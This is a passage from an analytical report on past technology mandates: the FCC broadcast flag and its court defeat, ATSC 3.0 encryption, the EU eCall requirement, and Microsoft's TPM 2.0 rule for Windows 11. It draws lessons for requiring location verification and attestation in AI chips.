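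It was also unclear who should approve the protection technologies. The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) and five electronics companies proposed four routes to approval. Under one, a technology would qualify if three major studios or broadcasters, including at least two studios, used or approved it. The FCC did not want one industry to have so much control over another's products, so it set up an interim process. A technology's owner would submit details of its security and licence terms, opponents would have 20 days to object, and the owner would have 10 days to reply. The FCC expected to decide within another 90 days. In 2004 it approved 13 technologies, including HDCP.

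### Why every receiver had to comply

A receiver that ignored the flag would show programmes perfectly and let its owner do more with them. Leaving out support for the flag would therefore have made a product more attractive, whereas leaving out HDCP made it worse. No private licence could correct this, because the broadcasters were not withholding anything that manufacturers needed. The FCC called the ability of all receivers to respond to the flag the "keystone" of the system, and it included PCs because exempting them would have defeated the purpose.

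Sets already sold would keep working and ignore the flag, and the FCC could not change that. It reasoned that in 2003 there were still too few of these sets to stop studios from supplying their best programmes, but that studios might hold back as more were sold. It therefore wanted to act early, although it admitted that mass copying of high-definition broadcasts was not yet imminent. By one estimate, uploading a one-hour programme over a home connection could take four days. The FCC's own tuner mandate made the problem more urgent, since its first deadline fell a year before the flag became compulsory.

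Even compliant sets could send programmes through unprotected analogue outputs, and a viewer could convert the analogue signal back to digital. Some technology companies argued that stations should encrypt their broadcasts instead of relying on the flag, so that a set without a key would show nothing. The FCC accepted that encryption was more secure but rejected it because owners of existing digital sets would have needed new equipment and agreeing on a standard might have taken years.

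### The librarians' challenge

Nine groups representing libraries and consumers challenged the FCC's broadcast flag rule in the D.C. Circuit in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005). They first had to establish *standing*, which meant showing a substantial probability that the rule would harm at least one of their members. When the judges asked for more evidence, the groups filed 13 sworn statements. One was from Peggy Hoon, a librarian at North Carolina State University. Her library helped a professor put short, password-protected clips from a Univision programme online for students learning Spanish remotely.

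The court found that the flag would probably stop the library from doing this. The MPAA argued that manufacturers might later win approval for equipment that allowed such uses, so any harm would result from the manufacturers' decisions and not the FCC's. The court called this argument "specious". The FCC did not contest standing.

The judges then turned to the FCC's authority. The FCC had relied entirely on *ancillary jurisdiction*, a power to regulate matters that no statute specifically assigns to it, in support of duties that statutes do assign. The Supreme Court had recognised this power in 1968, when it upheld early FCC rules on cable television. There are two conditions:

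1. The subject must fall within the FCC's general authority over interstate communication by wire or radio.
2. The rule must be "reasonably ancillary" to the effective performance of the FCC's statutory responsibilities.

The FCC had a good case on the second condition. Congress had told it to move the country to digital television, and viewers would not switch without attractive programmes. Studios and broadcasters warned that the best programmes would move to pay television, which could protect them.

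On the first condition, the FCC relied on the Communications Act's definition of radio communication, which includes "all instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to a transmission and mentions receipt. A television is apparatus for receiving broadcasts. The FCC admitted that it had never used its ancillary power over manufacturers in this way. But the Supreme Court had upheld the FCC's cable rules even though cable television had existed for almost 15 years before the FCC began regulating it. The FCC argued that the separate laws Congress had passed on tuners, captions and the V-chip did not prevent it from requiring something else. It also stressed that the rule covered one narrow function in one class of device.

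Judge Harry Edwards, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, held that the FCC failed the first condition. The definition covers apparatus only when it is incidental to a transmission, and the flag had no effect until the transmission was over. The FCC could regulate a television while it was receiving a broadcast, but not what it did with the programme afterwards. That decided the case, so the court did not rule on whether the flag was good policy or conflicted with copyright law.

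Edwards worried about how far the FCC's theory would reach. He cited a 1972 case in which a citizens' group wanted the FCC to halt construction of the Sears Tower in Chicago because the building would cause ghost images on televisions. The FCC had said it lacked the power, and another appeals court agreed that affecting communications was not enough to give the agency authority over construction.

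He also found support in two later statutes. In 1962 Congress gave the FCC authority over tuners but carefully limited it, which would have made little sense if the FCC already had broad power over receivers. In 1982 Congress authorized the FCC to set standards for how well home electronics withstand radio interference, which would have been unnecessary if the FCC already had that power.

The boundary between receiving a programme and using it is less clear than the court's opinion suggests, because a receiver could read the flag while the broadcast was still arriving. But the restriction applied to what the owner did with the programme after receiving it, and in 70 years the FCC had never claimed authority over that.

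### Why the digital tuner rule survived

The same court had upheld the digital tuner rule in October 2003, a week before the flag order, because the 1962 Act explicitly gave the FCC authority over what a television set could receive, but no statute mentioned copying a broadcast after it was received.

Congress could have explicitly authorised the FCC to require the broadcast flag. A statute required the V-chip, which also acts on a programme after the television has received it. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy voted for the flag despite doubts about the FCC's authority, and hoped that a court would review the rule before it took effect.

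The studios next turned to Congress. In 2006 a Senate committee approved a telecommunications bill that would have authorised the flag, but the full Senate never voted on it. The FCC deleted the unused rules in 2011, along with more than 80 other obsolete media regulations. The major networks kept broadcasting popular programmes in high definition without the flag, so the FCC's warning that studios would withhold them seems to have been exaggerated.

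### Encryption in ATSC 3.0 broadcasts

The newer ATSC 3.0 standard gave broadcasters another chance to protect their programmes. Most existing sets could not receive the new signal, so encrypting it would not make them any more obsolete. The ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a private body founded by the major networks and large station groups, runs the encryption scheme, which uses Widevine, a Google system that also protects streaming video.

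| | Broadcast flag | ATSC 3.0 encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Unencrypted | Encrypted if the station chooses |
| Receiver that does not comply | Shows the programme and can copy it freely | Cannot show encrypted programmes |
| What binds the maker | FCC rule | Private licence |
| Who sets the terms | FCC | A3SA and Google |

Broadcasters can now pressure receiver makers much as studios do through HDCP. SiliconDust makes the best-selling ATSC 3.0 receiver box on Amazon, but has not obtained approval to decrypt programmes. According to the FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the “Next Generation” Broadcast Television Standard* (2025), a group of broadcasters blames the lack of approval on the box's Huawei-owned chip supplier and a missing Widevine licence. SiliconDust says A3SA's side invented requirements after the company had certified several of its products. Thousands of viewers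 have complained to the FCC about encryption, and many had bought equipment that later stopped receiving some channels.

A3SA's rules let viewers make unlimited copies of encrypted programmes, keep them indefinitely and skip advertisements. But the rules apply only while a station also broadcasts in the older format, and the FCC has proposed letting stations drop it. Viewers could then lose these protections unless A3SA extended them or the FCC made them compulsory.

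The FCC has asked what authority it has over encryption and whether an encrypted service still counts as "broadcasting", which the Communications Act defines as transmissions intended to be received by the public. It has also asked whether a television that cannot decrypt a signal is "adequately receiving" it under the 1962 Act. If the FCC required ATSC 3.0 tuners that could decrypt programmes, manufacturers would need A3SA's approval to comply with a federal rule. Consumer groups objected that this would "outsource the operability of broadcast reception to a private entity". Public Knowledge (2026), one of those groups, welcomed the FCC's decision to question A3SA's role directly.

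The FCC probably has a stronger claim to regulate the stations' encryption than it had to require the flag, because it licenses the stations and they encrypt programmes before transmitting them. But in 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down FCC rules on how satellite television companies encode programmes, because the agency lacked the authority to impose them.

Broadcasters' arguments for encryption resemble those the studios made in 2003. The station owner Gray told FCC staff in March 2026 that professional sports leagues demand encryption where technically feasible, according to TV Tech's *Gray Stresses Importance of DRM for NextGen TV in FCC Sports Probe*. That autumn SiliconDust asked stations to turn encryption off during a national test of the emergency alert system. Kurz (2026) reported in *AWARN* that the AWARN Alliance, which promotes emergency alerts over ATSC 3.0, called the request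 inappropriate. Three services turned encryption off, but most kept it on, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Silicondust* (2026).

In August, the FCC was expected to issue its final order on ATSC 3.0 by the end of the year (Kurz 2026, *Will FreeCast Announcement Muddy the ATSC 3.0 R&O Waters?*). On 2 December, however, Brendan Carr said the FCC was not "all in" on the standard and would take up the future of broadcasters' frequencies in 2027 (Tayloe and Daneman 2026, *Carr*).

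### Agency authority after Loper Bright

In the broadcast flag case, the FCC asked the court to defer to its reading of the statute under *Chevron*. The FCC lost because the court held that an agency receives deference only where Congress has given it authority over the subject.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even when it is ambiguous. They may consider an agency's expertise, and Congress may still expressly leave some choices to an agency. Chief Justice Roberts, who had written the digital tuner ruling two decades earlier, wrote for the Court that the decision did not by itself overturn past cases decided under *Chevron*, so the tuner ruling remains good law.

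The change matters most where a statute is unclear. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit deferred to the FCC's view that the wiretap law covered broadband. In January 2025 another appeals court, citing *Loper Bright*, struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules after deciding for itself that broadband was an "information service" under a different statute. If an agency tried to stretch an old law to cover a new device, a court would now likewise decide for itself what the law meant.

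US export law already gives the Commerce Department authority over exports and re-exports of AI chips. That authority may be enough to make location verification a condition of an export licence, but it is a much weaker basis for requiring usage limits on chips that never leave the country. A vendor could argue, as the librarians did in the broadcast flag case, that the department's authority over a transaction does not extend to everything the device does later. Congress could avoid most of that dispute by naming the chips and the required functions in a statute.

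## eCall in European cars, from voluntary agreement to legal requirement

Unlike the broadcast flag, which failed because no statute mentioned it, eCall has its own law. The system makes a car dial 112, the European emergency number, after a serious crash. The European Union spent about a decade trying to introduce it by voluntary agreement before passing the law in 2015. New types of car and light van have had to include eCall since 31 March 2018.

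### From crash to emergency call

A crash severe enough to set off the airbags also triggers the eCall unit, which dials 112 over the mobile network. An occupant can make the same call by pressing an SOS button. The network uses a marker in the call to route it to an emergency centre that can handle eCalls. The unit then sends the *minimum set of data*, a message of at most 140 bytes, and opens a voice line between the car and the centre. The message includes the vehicle's identity, last three positions and direction of travel, the time, and the number of fastened seat belts, according to *Spoiler Alert* (Reed, 2025), a review for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity.

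eCall's data matters most when nobody in the car can speak and nobody else saw the crash. In March 2023 a 2016-model car without eCall left a slip road near Cardiff and hit trees that hid it from passing drivers. Nobody found it for about 46 hours, and three of the five occupants died.

Some carmakers send calls to their own service centre, which passes emergencies on to the public one. The law allows this as long as the car also has the public system and switches to it if the private one fails.

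### Why the voluntary phase failed

In 2004 the European Commission began inviting carmakers, governments and other organisations to sign a non-binding memorandum of understanding on eCall. Reed describes a plan to settle the standards by the end of 2005, run full-scale trials in 2006 and have eCall in all new vehicles by 2009.

The plan needed three groups to act, and each had reason to wait for the others. Installing the unit gave a carmaker little to offer buyers until emergency centres could read its data. Governments were reluctant to pay for new equipment in those centres while hardly any cars sent data. Mobile operators had to change their networks to recognise eCalls, which would earn them nothing. Some carmakers avoided the deadlock by selling private services with their own call centres, but these did not create a public system that worked in every car.

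In 2009 the Commission issued what it called a "last call" for the voluntary approach. Six countries, including the United Kingdom, still had not committed themselves, because of the cost. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) concluded that voluntary deployment had not made enough progress. The Union instead set a date for each group:

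| Group | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile operators | Recognise eCalls and route them correctly | 31 December 2014 (a recommendation) |
| Emergency centres | Receive and handle eCalls | 1 October 2017 |
| Carmakers | Build eCall into new types | 31 March 2018 |

The Commission originally proposed requiring eCall in cars from October 2015, but Parliament and the member states took almost two years to agree on the text, according to EENA's *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025). EENA, the European Emergency Number Association, campaigns for better emergency services.

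The deadlines required emergency call centres to be ready about six months before the first cars had to have eCall. A location-verification rule for AI chips would similarly need servers to be running before the first compliant chips shipped.

### What the law requires of the unit

The regulation requires that eCall can be triggered automatically and manually, and that the car warns its occupants if a fault would prevent a call. The satellite receiver must work with Galileo, Europe's navigation system, and EGNOS, which improves the accuracy of GPS over Europe. Carmakers may add support for other navigation systems. The requirement also helped Galileo, since every new type of car would contain a receiver for it.

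The Commission set out the tests in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/79* (2017). In one, a laboratory subjects the eCall unit to a violent deceleration and then checks that it can still make a call. A crash can also cut off the car's main battery, but the Commission adopted test procedures for back-up power supplies only in 2025, according to IGARR's *EU* (2025), a briefing from a research institute on car regulation.

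Drivers might have objected to a device that could track them, so lawmakers added strict privacy terms. The unit must not be traceable or allow constant tracking. It must continually delete all but the car's last three positions, and may not release those before an eCall. A unit that handles only public eCalls meets these terms by staying off the mobile network until it is triggered, so the network operator has no record of the car's movements. A carmaker's other connected services may transmit all the time, but they must not exchange personal data with the public eCall system.

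These terms seem to have worked politically, since EENA reports that eCall no longer raises privacy concerns. They would not suit location verification for AI chips, because an export-control office would want to be able to verify a chip's location at any time.

### One approval for the whole Union

To sell a new model in the EU, a carmaker takes the design to the approval authority of one member state. A testing organisation appointed by that authority checks sample vehicles and components against dozens of rules, including the one on eCall. If the design passes, the authority grants type approval and every other member state must accept it, as with tachographs. This *mutual recognition* spares carmakers from repeating the tests in each country.

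The carmaker then issues a *certificate of conformity* with every car, declaring that the car matches the approved type. National authorities will not normally register a new car without a valid certificate, and owners cannot lawfully drive an unregistered car on public roads. Japanese and Korean carmakers therefore had to comply, as German ones did.

Under mutual recognition, one lenient or careless authority can let a bad design into every country. Carmakers choose where to apply, and an authority may be reluctant to act against a large local employer. Volkswagen obtained approval for diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. The EU later gave the Commission power to test cars itself and to fine carmakers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

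Governments that wanted common security features in AI chips could also agree to recognise one another's approvals. They would need similar checks on the approving authorities, and tests that a chip could not detect.

### Why new types came first

The 2018 deadline applied only to new *types* of vehicle, meaning new designs. A carmaker could keep building a model approved before that date without adding eCall. The regulation's preamble says carmakers needed enough time to adapt, and it is much easier to plan the wiring, antenna and crash sensors for a new model than to change one already in production. The regulation covered only cars and light vans because these already had a suitable trigger for eCall.

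Fewer new cars were exempt as carmakers replaced their models. By 2024, 99.5% of new cars sold in the UK, which kept the rule after leaving the EU, had eCall. The share of all cars on the road with eCall grew more slowly. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) estimated that nearly a third of British cars and vans had it. In Finland, where new registrations replace only about 3.2% of the fleet each year, the share in 2025 was 12.5%.

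In British carmakers' experience, a mandatory feature takes 15 to 20 years to reach nearly every vehicle. Its share of miles driven grows faster than its share of cars, because newer cars are driven more. British cars average about 8,100 miles a year in their first three years and 6,400 in the next three.

### Lives saved, in forecasts and in practice

Before the mandate, most European forecasts suggested that eCall would prevent between 2% and 9% of road deaths if all or most cars had it. In one of the more careful studies, doctors reviewed Finnish road deaths from 2001 to 2003. They excluded people whose injuries would have killed them even with immediate help, then judged which of the others would very probably have lived if help had come sooner. Those people made up 3.6% of all the deaths studied.

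The law required the Commission to report on eCall's achievements by March 2021. Yet *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland* (Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues, 2026) found no earlier study anywhere of eCall's actual effect on road safety. It estimated that automatic eCalls saved about one life in Finland from 2019 to 2023.

The estimate began with 751 crashes reported by automatic eCalls, of which about 41 killed or seriously injured someone. To estimate the time eCall had saved, the researchers measured how long it took for somebody to report the same crash another way. In 92% of the crashes with injuries or deaths, another report came within five minutes. That left roughly three serious crashes in which eCall had saved at least five minutes, with about three people seriously hurt. The researchers multiplied these three people by 36%, the share of road deaths that were not immediate, to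 get one life saved.

The last step is weak because the share of those killed who initially survived the crash does not show how many injured people would have died without faster help. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency that commissioned the study, acknowledged that it had not identified any crash in which eCall prevented a death.

The estimate of one life saved is roughly consistent with the old Finnish forecast, which assumed that every car and van had eCall. About 840 people died in Finnish car and van crashes during the five years, and the forecast's 3.6% reduction would be about 30 lives. But only about 8% of Finnish cars had eCall in 2022, which reduces the expected number to two or three. The study also left out calls routed through carmakers, and including them could raise its estimate to 1.8 lives at most. Mesimäki and colleagues expect eCall to save about ten lives in total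 by 2035.

Other evidence gives little support to the larger forecasts. The Swedish government agency Transport Analysis (2024) made a rough comparison and found no clear difference in response times between automatic and ordinary calls. EENA wrote that eCall's ability to save lives "has been proven", and noted that European centres received 658,000 eCalls in 2023, up from 421,000 in 2021. But the number of calls is a poor measure of lives saved, because most eCalls are false.

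### False calls and the readiness of emergency centres

In 15 countries that gave EENA figures for 2024, only 53,682 of 356,746 eCalls, or 15%, concerned real emergencies. In Portugal 98.3% were false. The Finnish study shows how much depends on the trigger:

| Type of eCall in Finland | Share that were false |
|---|---|
| Manual (SOS button) | 94.0% |
| Automatic | 55.3% |
| Forwarded by a carmaker's service centre | 1.9% |

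False eCalls happen when people press the button out of curiosity, children play with it, or dealers demonstrate it to customers. Snow ploughs and failing batteries have also set off automatic calls from parked cars. Carmakers' service centres filter out most false calls, but Finnish dispatchers said routing calls through these centres could cause significant delays.

The regulation requires carmakers to design the manual control "to avoid mishandling", but it sets no limit on false calls. Reed found that the owner's manual for one version of the Vauxhall Corsa, among Britain's best-selling cars, instructed drivers to change their privacy settings by pressing the SOS and breakdown buttons together. A driver who missed the breakdown button would call the emergency services.

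False calls also weaken the system's main advantage. If a centre waits for someone to confirm a crash before sending help, eCall does little for an unconscious driver. Location checks on AI chips could have a similar problem. If network faults caused most of the suspicious results, investigators might stop following them up promptly.

All EU countries now have centres that can receive eCalls, but many centres cannot make full use of them. When a call drops, operators often cannot ring the car back, because phone networks block some of the numbers assigned to eCall units. Reed found that UK emergency services did not fully use the data and that most of the call-centre staff he surveyed had received little or no training on eCall.

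### Cars that depend on closing networks

The original eCall unit sends its data as tones during a voice call, as a dial-up modem did. The technical standards assumed a *circuit-switched* network, which reserves a channel for the whole call. The older 2G and 3G mobile networks work this way, but 4G and 5G networks break everything into packets and have no such channels.

The 2015 regulation referred to those standards by name, so it was in effect a design mandate tied to 2G and 3G. Operators were already building 4G networks, and a car may remain in use for 15 years or more. The mobile operators' association pointed out the dependence in GSMA (2019). The Commission had power to update the standards without a new law, and a test specification for a packet-based version existed by 2018. But the Commission did not make the change until 2024, six years after the mandate began. It then adopted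 two regulations, one for vehicles and one for emergency centres, which set these dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Carmakers may obtain approval for eCall over 4G or 5G |
| 1 January 2026 | New types must use it, and existing emergency centres must be able to receive it |
| 1 January 2027 | All new cars and light vans with eCall must use it |

The 2027 step covers existing designs, which the 2018 rule did not. From that date, according to IGARR's *EU* (2024), certificates of conformity are no longer valid for new cars whose eCall works only on 2G or 3G, so nobody can register the cars. Carmakers complained about the short notice. The European Commission replied that without these dates, new cars would lose eCall soon after registration.

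None of this helps cars already on the road. A consultancy's study for the Commission estimated that 64 million vehicles could lose eCall (European Commission, *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down*, 2026). Emergency centres must accept the older calls as long as any 2G or 3G network operates in their country, but no EU rule requires an operator to keep one running. In Germany, Telekom plans to close its 2G network in June 2028. Vodafone plans to close its own that September, except for critical uses such as eCall, which it plans to support until 2030 (Euro Security, *NG eCall*).

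The simplest fix would be a software update, but it may not work even for cars that have a 4G modem. PFA (2022), which represents the French car industry, said an over-the-air update was not feasible for these cars because it would affect the modem's firmware. Owners could instead buy a separate device, as Baldini, Brahmi and Carabin (2026) discuss in a study for the Commission's research centre. The consultancy does not expect such devices before 2030. The consultancy also advised the Commission to urge every country to keep at least one of the old networks until at least 2030. If the networks closed that year, owners would have little or no time to install the devices.

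Each group again has reasons to leave the problem to someone else. 5GAA (2024), an association of car and telecoms companies, called it unrealistic to keep the old networks running, which use radio frequencies needed for 4G and 5G, consume more energy and have poor security. In a January 2026 statement, EENA recommended delaying the closures until the problems with emergency calls were solved. The original law required carmakers to install eCall but did not make anyone responsible for keeping it working throughout a car's life.

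Rules for AI chips would need to settle who must keep the verification servers running, and for how long. The problem should be easier for chips than for cars, because owners tend to replace chips sooner and vendors can often update the firmware.

Losing eCall may do only modest harm, since its benefits have been modest. Transport Analysis estimated that a complete shutdown in 2028 would leave about 800,000 Swedish cars and light trucks without working eCall. It estimated that this would lead to one to four deaths and 10 to 32 serious injuries over the following five years.

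## TPM 2.0 and Windows 11, 2016–2026

The European eCall law applied only to new cars. Microsoft's mandate for PCs, which no law required, began the same way but later affected existing machines too. In July 2016 the company started requiring new models of Windows 10 PC to include a security component called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and few buyers noticed. In 2021 it made the current version, TPM 2.0, a condition of running Windows 11, which shut out many PCs that people already owned.

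### What the module does

A TPM can create cryptographic keys, store them apart from the rest of the computer, and use them on request without revealing them to Windows or any other software. It also records which software loaded when the PC started, and can sign that record for someone else to check. Researchers propose the same kind of attestation for AI chips.

To build the record, each program in the start-up sequence calculates a *hash* of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The TPM then combines this fingerprint with the value already in one of its registers:

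new value = hash (old value, fingerprint of the next program)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, and the register normally resets only when the PC restarts. A malicious program that loads early therefore leaves a trace it can't erase. The weak point is the first program in the sequence, which has to be trustworthy because nothing measures it.

An employer that wants to check a laptop sends it a random number. The TPM signs the number together with the register values, using a key that the employer can trace to a genuine TPM. The random number stops the laptop from replaying an old report. A TPM can also *seal* a key, releasing it only if the registers hold the expected values. Windows' disk encryption, BitLocker, can use this to keep a thief from reading a stolen laptop's disk in another machine.

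Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* describes TPMs as "passive", meaning they receive commands and return responses. A TPM can't stop a program from running, so another party has to read what the TPM reports and decide how to respond.

A TPM can be a separate chip on the motherboard (discrete), dedicated circuits inside another chip (integrated), or a program that runs in an isolated part of the main processor (firmware). Windows uses all three in the same way. A discrete TPM generally resists physical tampering best, and a PC maker can have it certified separately from the rest of the machine. A firmware TPM needs no extra component, which made a mandate much cheaper.

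### An industry standard and its critics

In October 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to develop what they called trusted computing, and more than 70 companies joined within a month. Its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, has published the TPM standard since 2003 and released TPM 2.0 in 2014.

Critics feared that the technology would be used against PC owners. If a film service or software company could check remotely what a PC was running, it could refuse to serve any PC whose owner had changed its software. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing". By 2015 he thought the TPMs then in PCs were harmless, because attempts to use them for copy protection had failed. He later said that TPM 2.0 was the threat he had warned about.

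For more than a decade, TPMs were mostly a feature of business PCs. Companies wanted to encrypt laptops, and some governments' purchasing rules required TPMs. Unlike the Clipper chip, the TPM was useful to these customers, and no government held a copy of the keys. But their demand did little to bring TPMs to home PCs.

### The certification rule of 2016

Microsoft planned to require TPM 2.0 for Windows 8.1 certification from January 2015, but made it optional a few weeks beforehand. For Windows 10, it required PC makers to include TPM 2.0 and switch it on by default from 28 July 2016, both in every new model and in any existing model that received a major hardware update such as a new processor. Microsoft enforced the rule through its hardware certification programme, according to CIO's *Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (2016).

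PC makers needed certification to sell their machines as Windows PCs, and few had another operating system that most customers would accept. Windows runs on more than 1.4 billion active devices, according to Microsoft's *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365* (2025). A maker that refused to include a TPM would have lost far more than the feature cost.

The cost was also low. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* noted that Microsoft accepted either a discrete or a firmware TPM. Intel and AMD had already built the firmware version into many of their processors, so PC makers only had to configure and enable it on those machines. Microsoft required TPMs to support the commands in the published standard but let PC makers choose the hardware.

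The mandate applied only to certified products. People who build their own PCs buy motherboards separately, and Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* says that most of these come with the TPM turned off. The mandate also didn't cover Apple, whose computers use the company's own security hardware, which isn't compatible with the TPM standard.

### Windows 11 and PCs already in use

When Microsoft announced Windows 11 in June 2021, it required TPM 2.0, a start-up check called Secure Boot, and a processor from an approved list. The list began with Intel's eighth generation and AMD's Ryzen 2000 series, which had first shipped about four years earlier, according to Dark Reading's *New CPU Baseline for Windows 11 Will Ensure Better Security, Microsoft Says*.

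The 2016 rule affected people only when they bought a new PC, and few would have known that it added anything to the price. Under the 2021 rule, some people could not get the next version of Windows on a computer they already owned and that still worked well. Digital Trends pointed out that Microsoft's list of supported processors left out AMD's first Ryzen chips, released only four years earlier, in 2017. A PC with one of these chips could have the working TPM 2.0 that Microsoft required and still not qualify for the upgrade.

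Microsoft also explained the rule badly. Many PCs failed only because the TPM was switched off, but Microsoft's compatibility checker at first gave owners too little information to work this out. Some motherboards had a socket for an add-on TPM, and TechPowerUp's *Certain "Special Purpose Systems" Variants of Windows 11 Ship Without the TPM* (2021) reported that scalpers were interested in the modules.

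In August 2021 Microsoft added a few seventh-generation Intel processors but otherwise kept the requirements. Its *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) defended them partly on reliability. Among PCs testing early versions of Windows 11, those that fell short of the requirements had 52% more serious crashes than those that met them. The absolute difference may be small, because the compliant PCs were 99.8% crash-free. If that figure is a share of devices, about 0.3% of noncompliant PCs crashed, compared with 0.2% of compliant ones.

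Estimates of how many PCs the rules excluded are rough. A survey of 30 million Windows devices by the IT management company Lansweeper, cited by Verdict, found that nearly half did not have a TPM enabled. That figure overstates the problem because it includes PCs whose owners could turn the TPM on. A later analysis of all the hardware requirements by ControlUp, another IT management company, found that 13% of business PCs and a quarter of consumer ones could not upgrade directly, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2026*. If those shares held across 1.4 billion devices, the total would be between 180 and 350 million.

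Microsoft's answer to these owners was reasonable, at least at first. They could keep using Windows 10, which Microsoft had promised to support until October 2025, ten years after its launch. They could also install Windows 11 from a downloaded file on a PC with an unapproved processor, but without a guarantee of updates. Like displays that lacked HDCP, the older PCs kept working but lost access to something new, and they would eventually lose security updates too.

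### The end of Windows 10 support

Support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. Microsoft first planned to charge home users for another year of security updates, then added free options in June 2025. Later that year it eased the terms in the European Economic Area (EEA) after pressure from consumer groups, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Offers Free Windows 10 ESU to EEA Consumers Through October 2026*.

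| Customer | First year, to October 2026 | Second year, to October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Home users outside the EEA | Free with settings synced to Microsoft's cloud; otherwise 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points or $30 | Included |
| Home users in the EEA | Free with a Microsoft account | Included |
| Businesses | $61 per PC | $122 per PC |

In June 2026, Microsoft added a second free year of Windows 10 security updates by changing the end date on its web pages, without an announcement (James, 2026, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*). A shortage of memory chips was pushing up the price of new PCs at the time. One licence covers up to ten of a home user's PCs, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*.

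Businesses got no such relief, and a company that skipped the first year and joined in the second has to pay for both years, a total of $183 per PC, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 10 ESU Year 2* (2026). The Dutch article *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026) reports that the price doubles again in the third year, which would bring the total to about $427. It also reports a rise of more than 18% in average PC prices in 2026, so companies pay more whether they keep their old PCs or replace them.

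The deadline led many people, but not all, to switch to Windows 11 before or after it passed. StatCounter, which estimates shares from web traffic, put Windows 11 at 53.5% of Windows desktops in July 2025 and 68.9% in July 2026 (DoNews, *Win11全球桌面市占率达68.93%居首*), down from a peak of 71.8% in May 2026 (DoNews, *Windows 10市场份额回升至28.1%，Win11微降至69.92%*). Few people go back to an older version of Windows, so the decline from May to July probably reflects changes in StatCounter's sample more than changes in which version people use. By October, five years after its release, Windows 11 was above 70% again (Le Comptoir du Hardware, *Windows 11 a 5 ans*, 2026).

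A larger share of business PCs had moved off Windows 10. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reports that 16.9% were still running it in July 2026, based on Lansweeper's data on business networks. None of these figures measures how many PCs have a TPM, since many Windows 10 machines have one but have not been upgraded.

### Exceptions for special systems and for China

Microsoft allowed exceptions from the start. With Microsoft's approval, PC makers could leave the TPM off in special-purpose commercial systems, custom orders and machines with a customer's own version of Windows, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft eases Windows 11 TPM requirement, but probably not for you*. Microsoft's *Minimum System Requirements for Windows IoT Enterprise* also lists the module as optional in a long-term edition of Windows 11 for equipment such as industrial machines. Windows Server 2025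 installs without a TPM and requires one only for features that depend on it, according to Heise's *Microsoft sticks to system requirements for Windows 11*. Microsoft could have treated home PCs the same way, leaving some security features off on machines that could not support them.

When Windows 11 came out in October 2021, many people in China could not install it because their PCs had no TPM. Ye, in *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*, attributed this to a 1999 Chinese ban on foreign TPMs on national security grounds. China had developed its own equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which uses Chinese encryption methods.

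The ban was probably more complicated than that. No TPM was on sale in 1999, so the original restriction must have covered foreign encryption products more generally. The Trusted Computing Group has also assigned TPM vendor identifiers to Chinese companies, including Lenovo and Nationz, so a TPM built to the international standard was not necessarily foreign.

Microsoft accommodated these governments instead of withholding Windows. William Li, a semiconductor analyst, told the *South China Morning Post* that Microsoft offered versions without the TPM requirement for China and Russia. According to Carnevale's *China can't run Windows 11 because foreign TPM chips are banned*, these versions went to large customers, not ordinary consumers. Microsoft had earlier produced an edition of Windows 10 that let the Chinese government use its own encryption. It made these exceptions for China even though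 Windows was a dominant platform and China supplied less than 2% of the company's revenue in 2019.

The TPM standard has become easier for governments to accept. TPM 1.2 required particular encryption methods, while TPM 2.0 supports a wider choice, including Chinese ones. Microsoft says this may reduce the need for exceptions in some countries. A standard for AI chips could likewise define what a chip must report and let each country choose the cryptography. Governments would still have to agree on whose certificates to trust, which is harder because a rival's authority might certify a chip that the rival had secretly altered.

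### How much security the requirement added

A TPM clearly protects against some attacks. A thief can't easily guess a short PIN, because the TPM limits the number of attempts. A stolen laptop with an encrypted disk reveals little. An employer can detect altered start-up software, which ordinary software can't do reliably, since malware that loads first can feed false information to everything that loads later.

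The module does much less against an attack that begins after Windows has started. If a user opens a malicious attachment, the program runs with the user's permissions and can encrypt or steal files while the TPM's start-up record remains normal. SlashGear's *This Is Why The Windows 11 TPM 2.0 Is Non-Negotiable For Microsoft* reports that David Weston, Microsoft's head of operating system security, said in 2021 that PCs needed this kind of hardware to help protect against ransomware. The TPM may help indirectly, by protecting login credentials that intruders use to spread through a network. But some of the benefits that Microsoft cited in defending the 2021 requirements come from Secure Boot or newer processors.

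A survey commissioned by Microsoft reported 62% fewer security incidents on new Windows 11 PCs than on Windows 10 devices. Besides a TPM, the new PCs had newer processors and several other protections switched on, and companies that replace their computers promptly may be more careful about security. The survey therefore can't show how much of the difference, if any, was due to the TPM.

Owners of the excluded PCs may have become less safe. According to *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10*, the average business PC has 1,903 known unfixed flaws on Windows 10, compared with 652 on Windows 11. Many of the Windows 10 PCs could run Windows 11, but their owners have put off upgrading, so the hardware requirement explains only part of the gap. Free updates have limited the harm to home users who enrol, but they must do so themselves.

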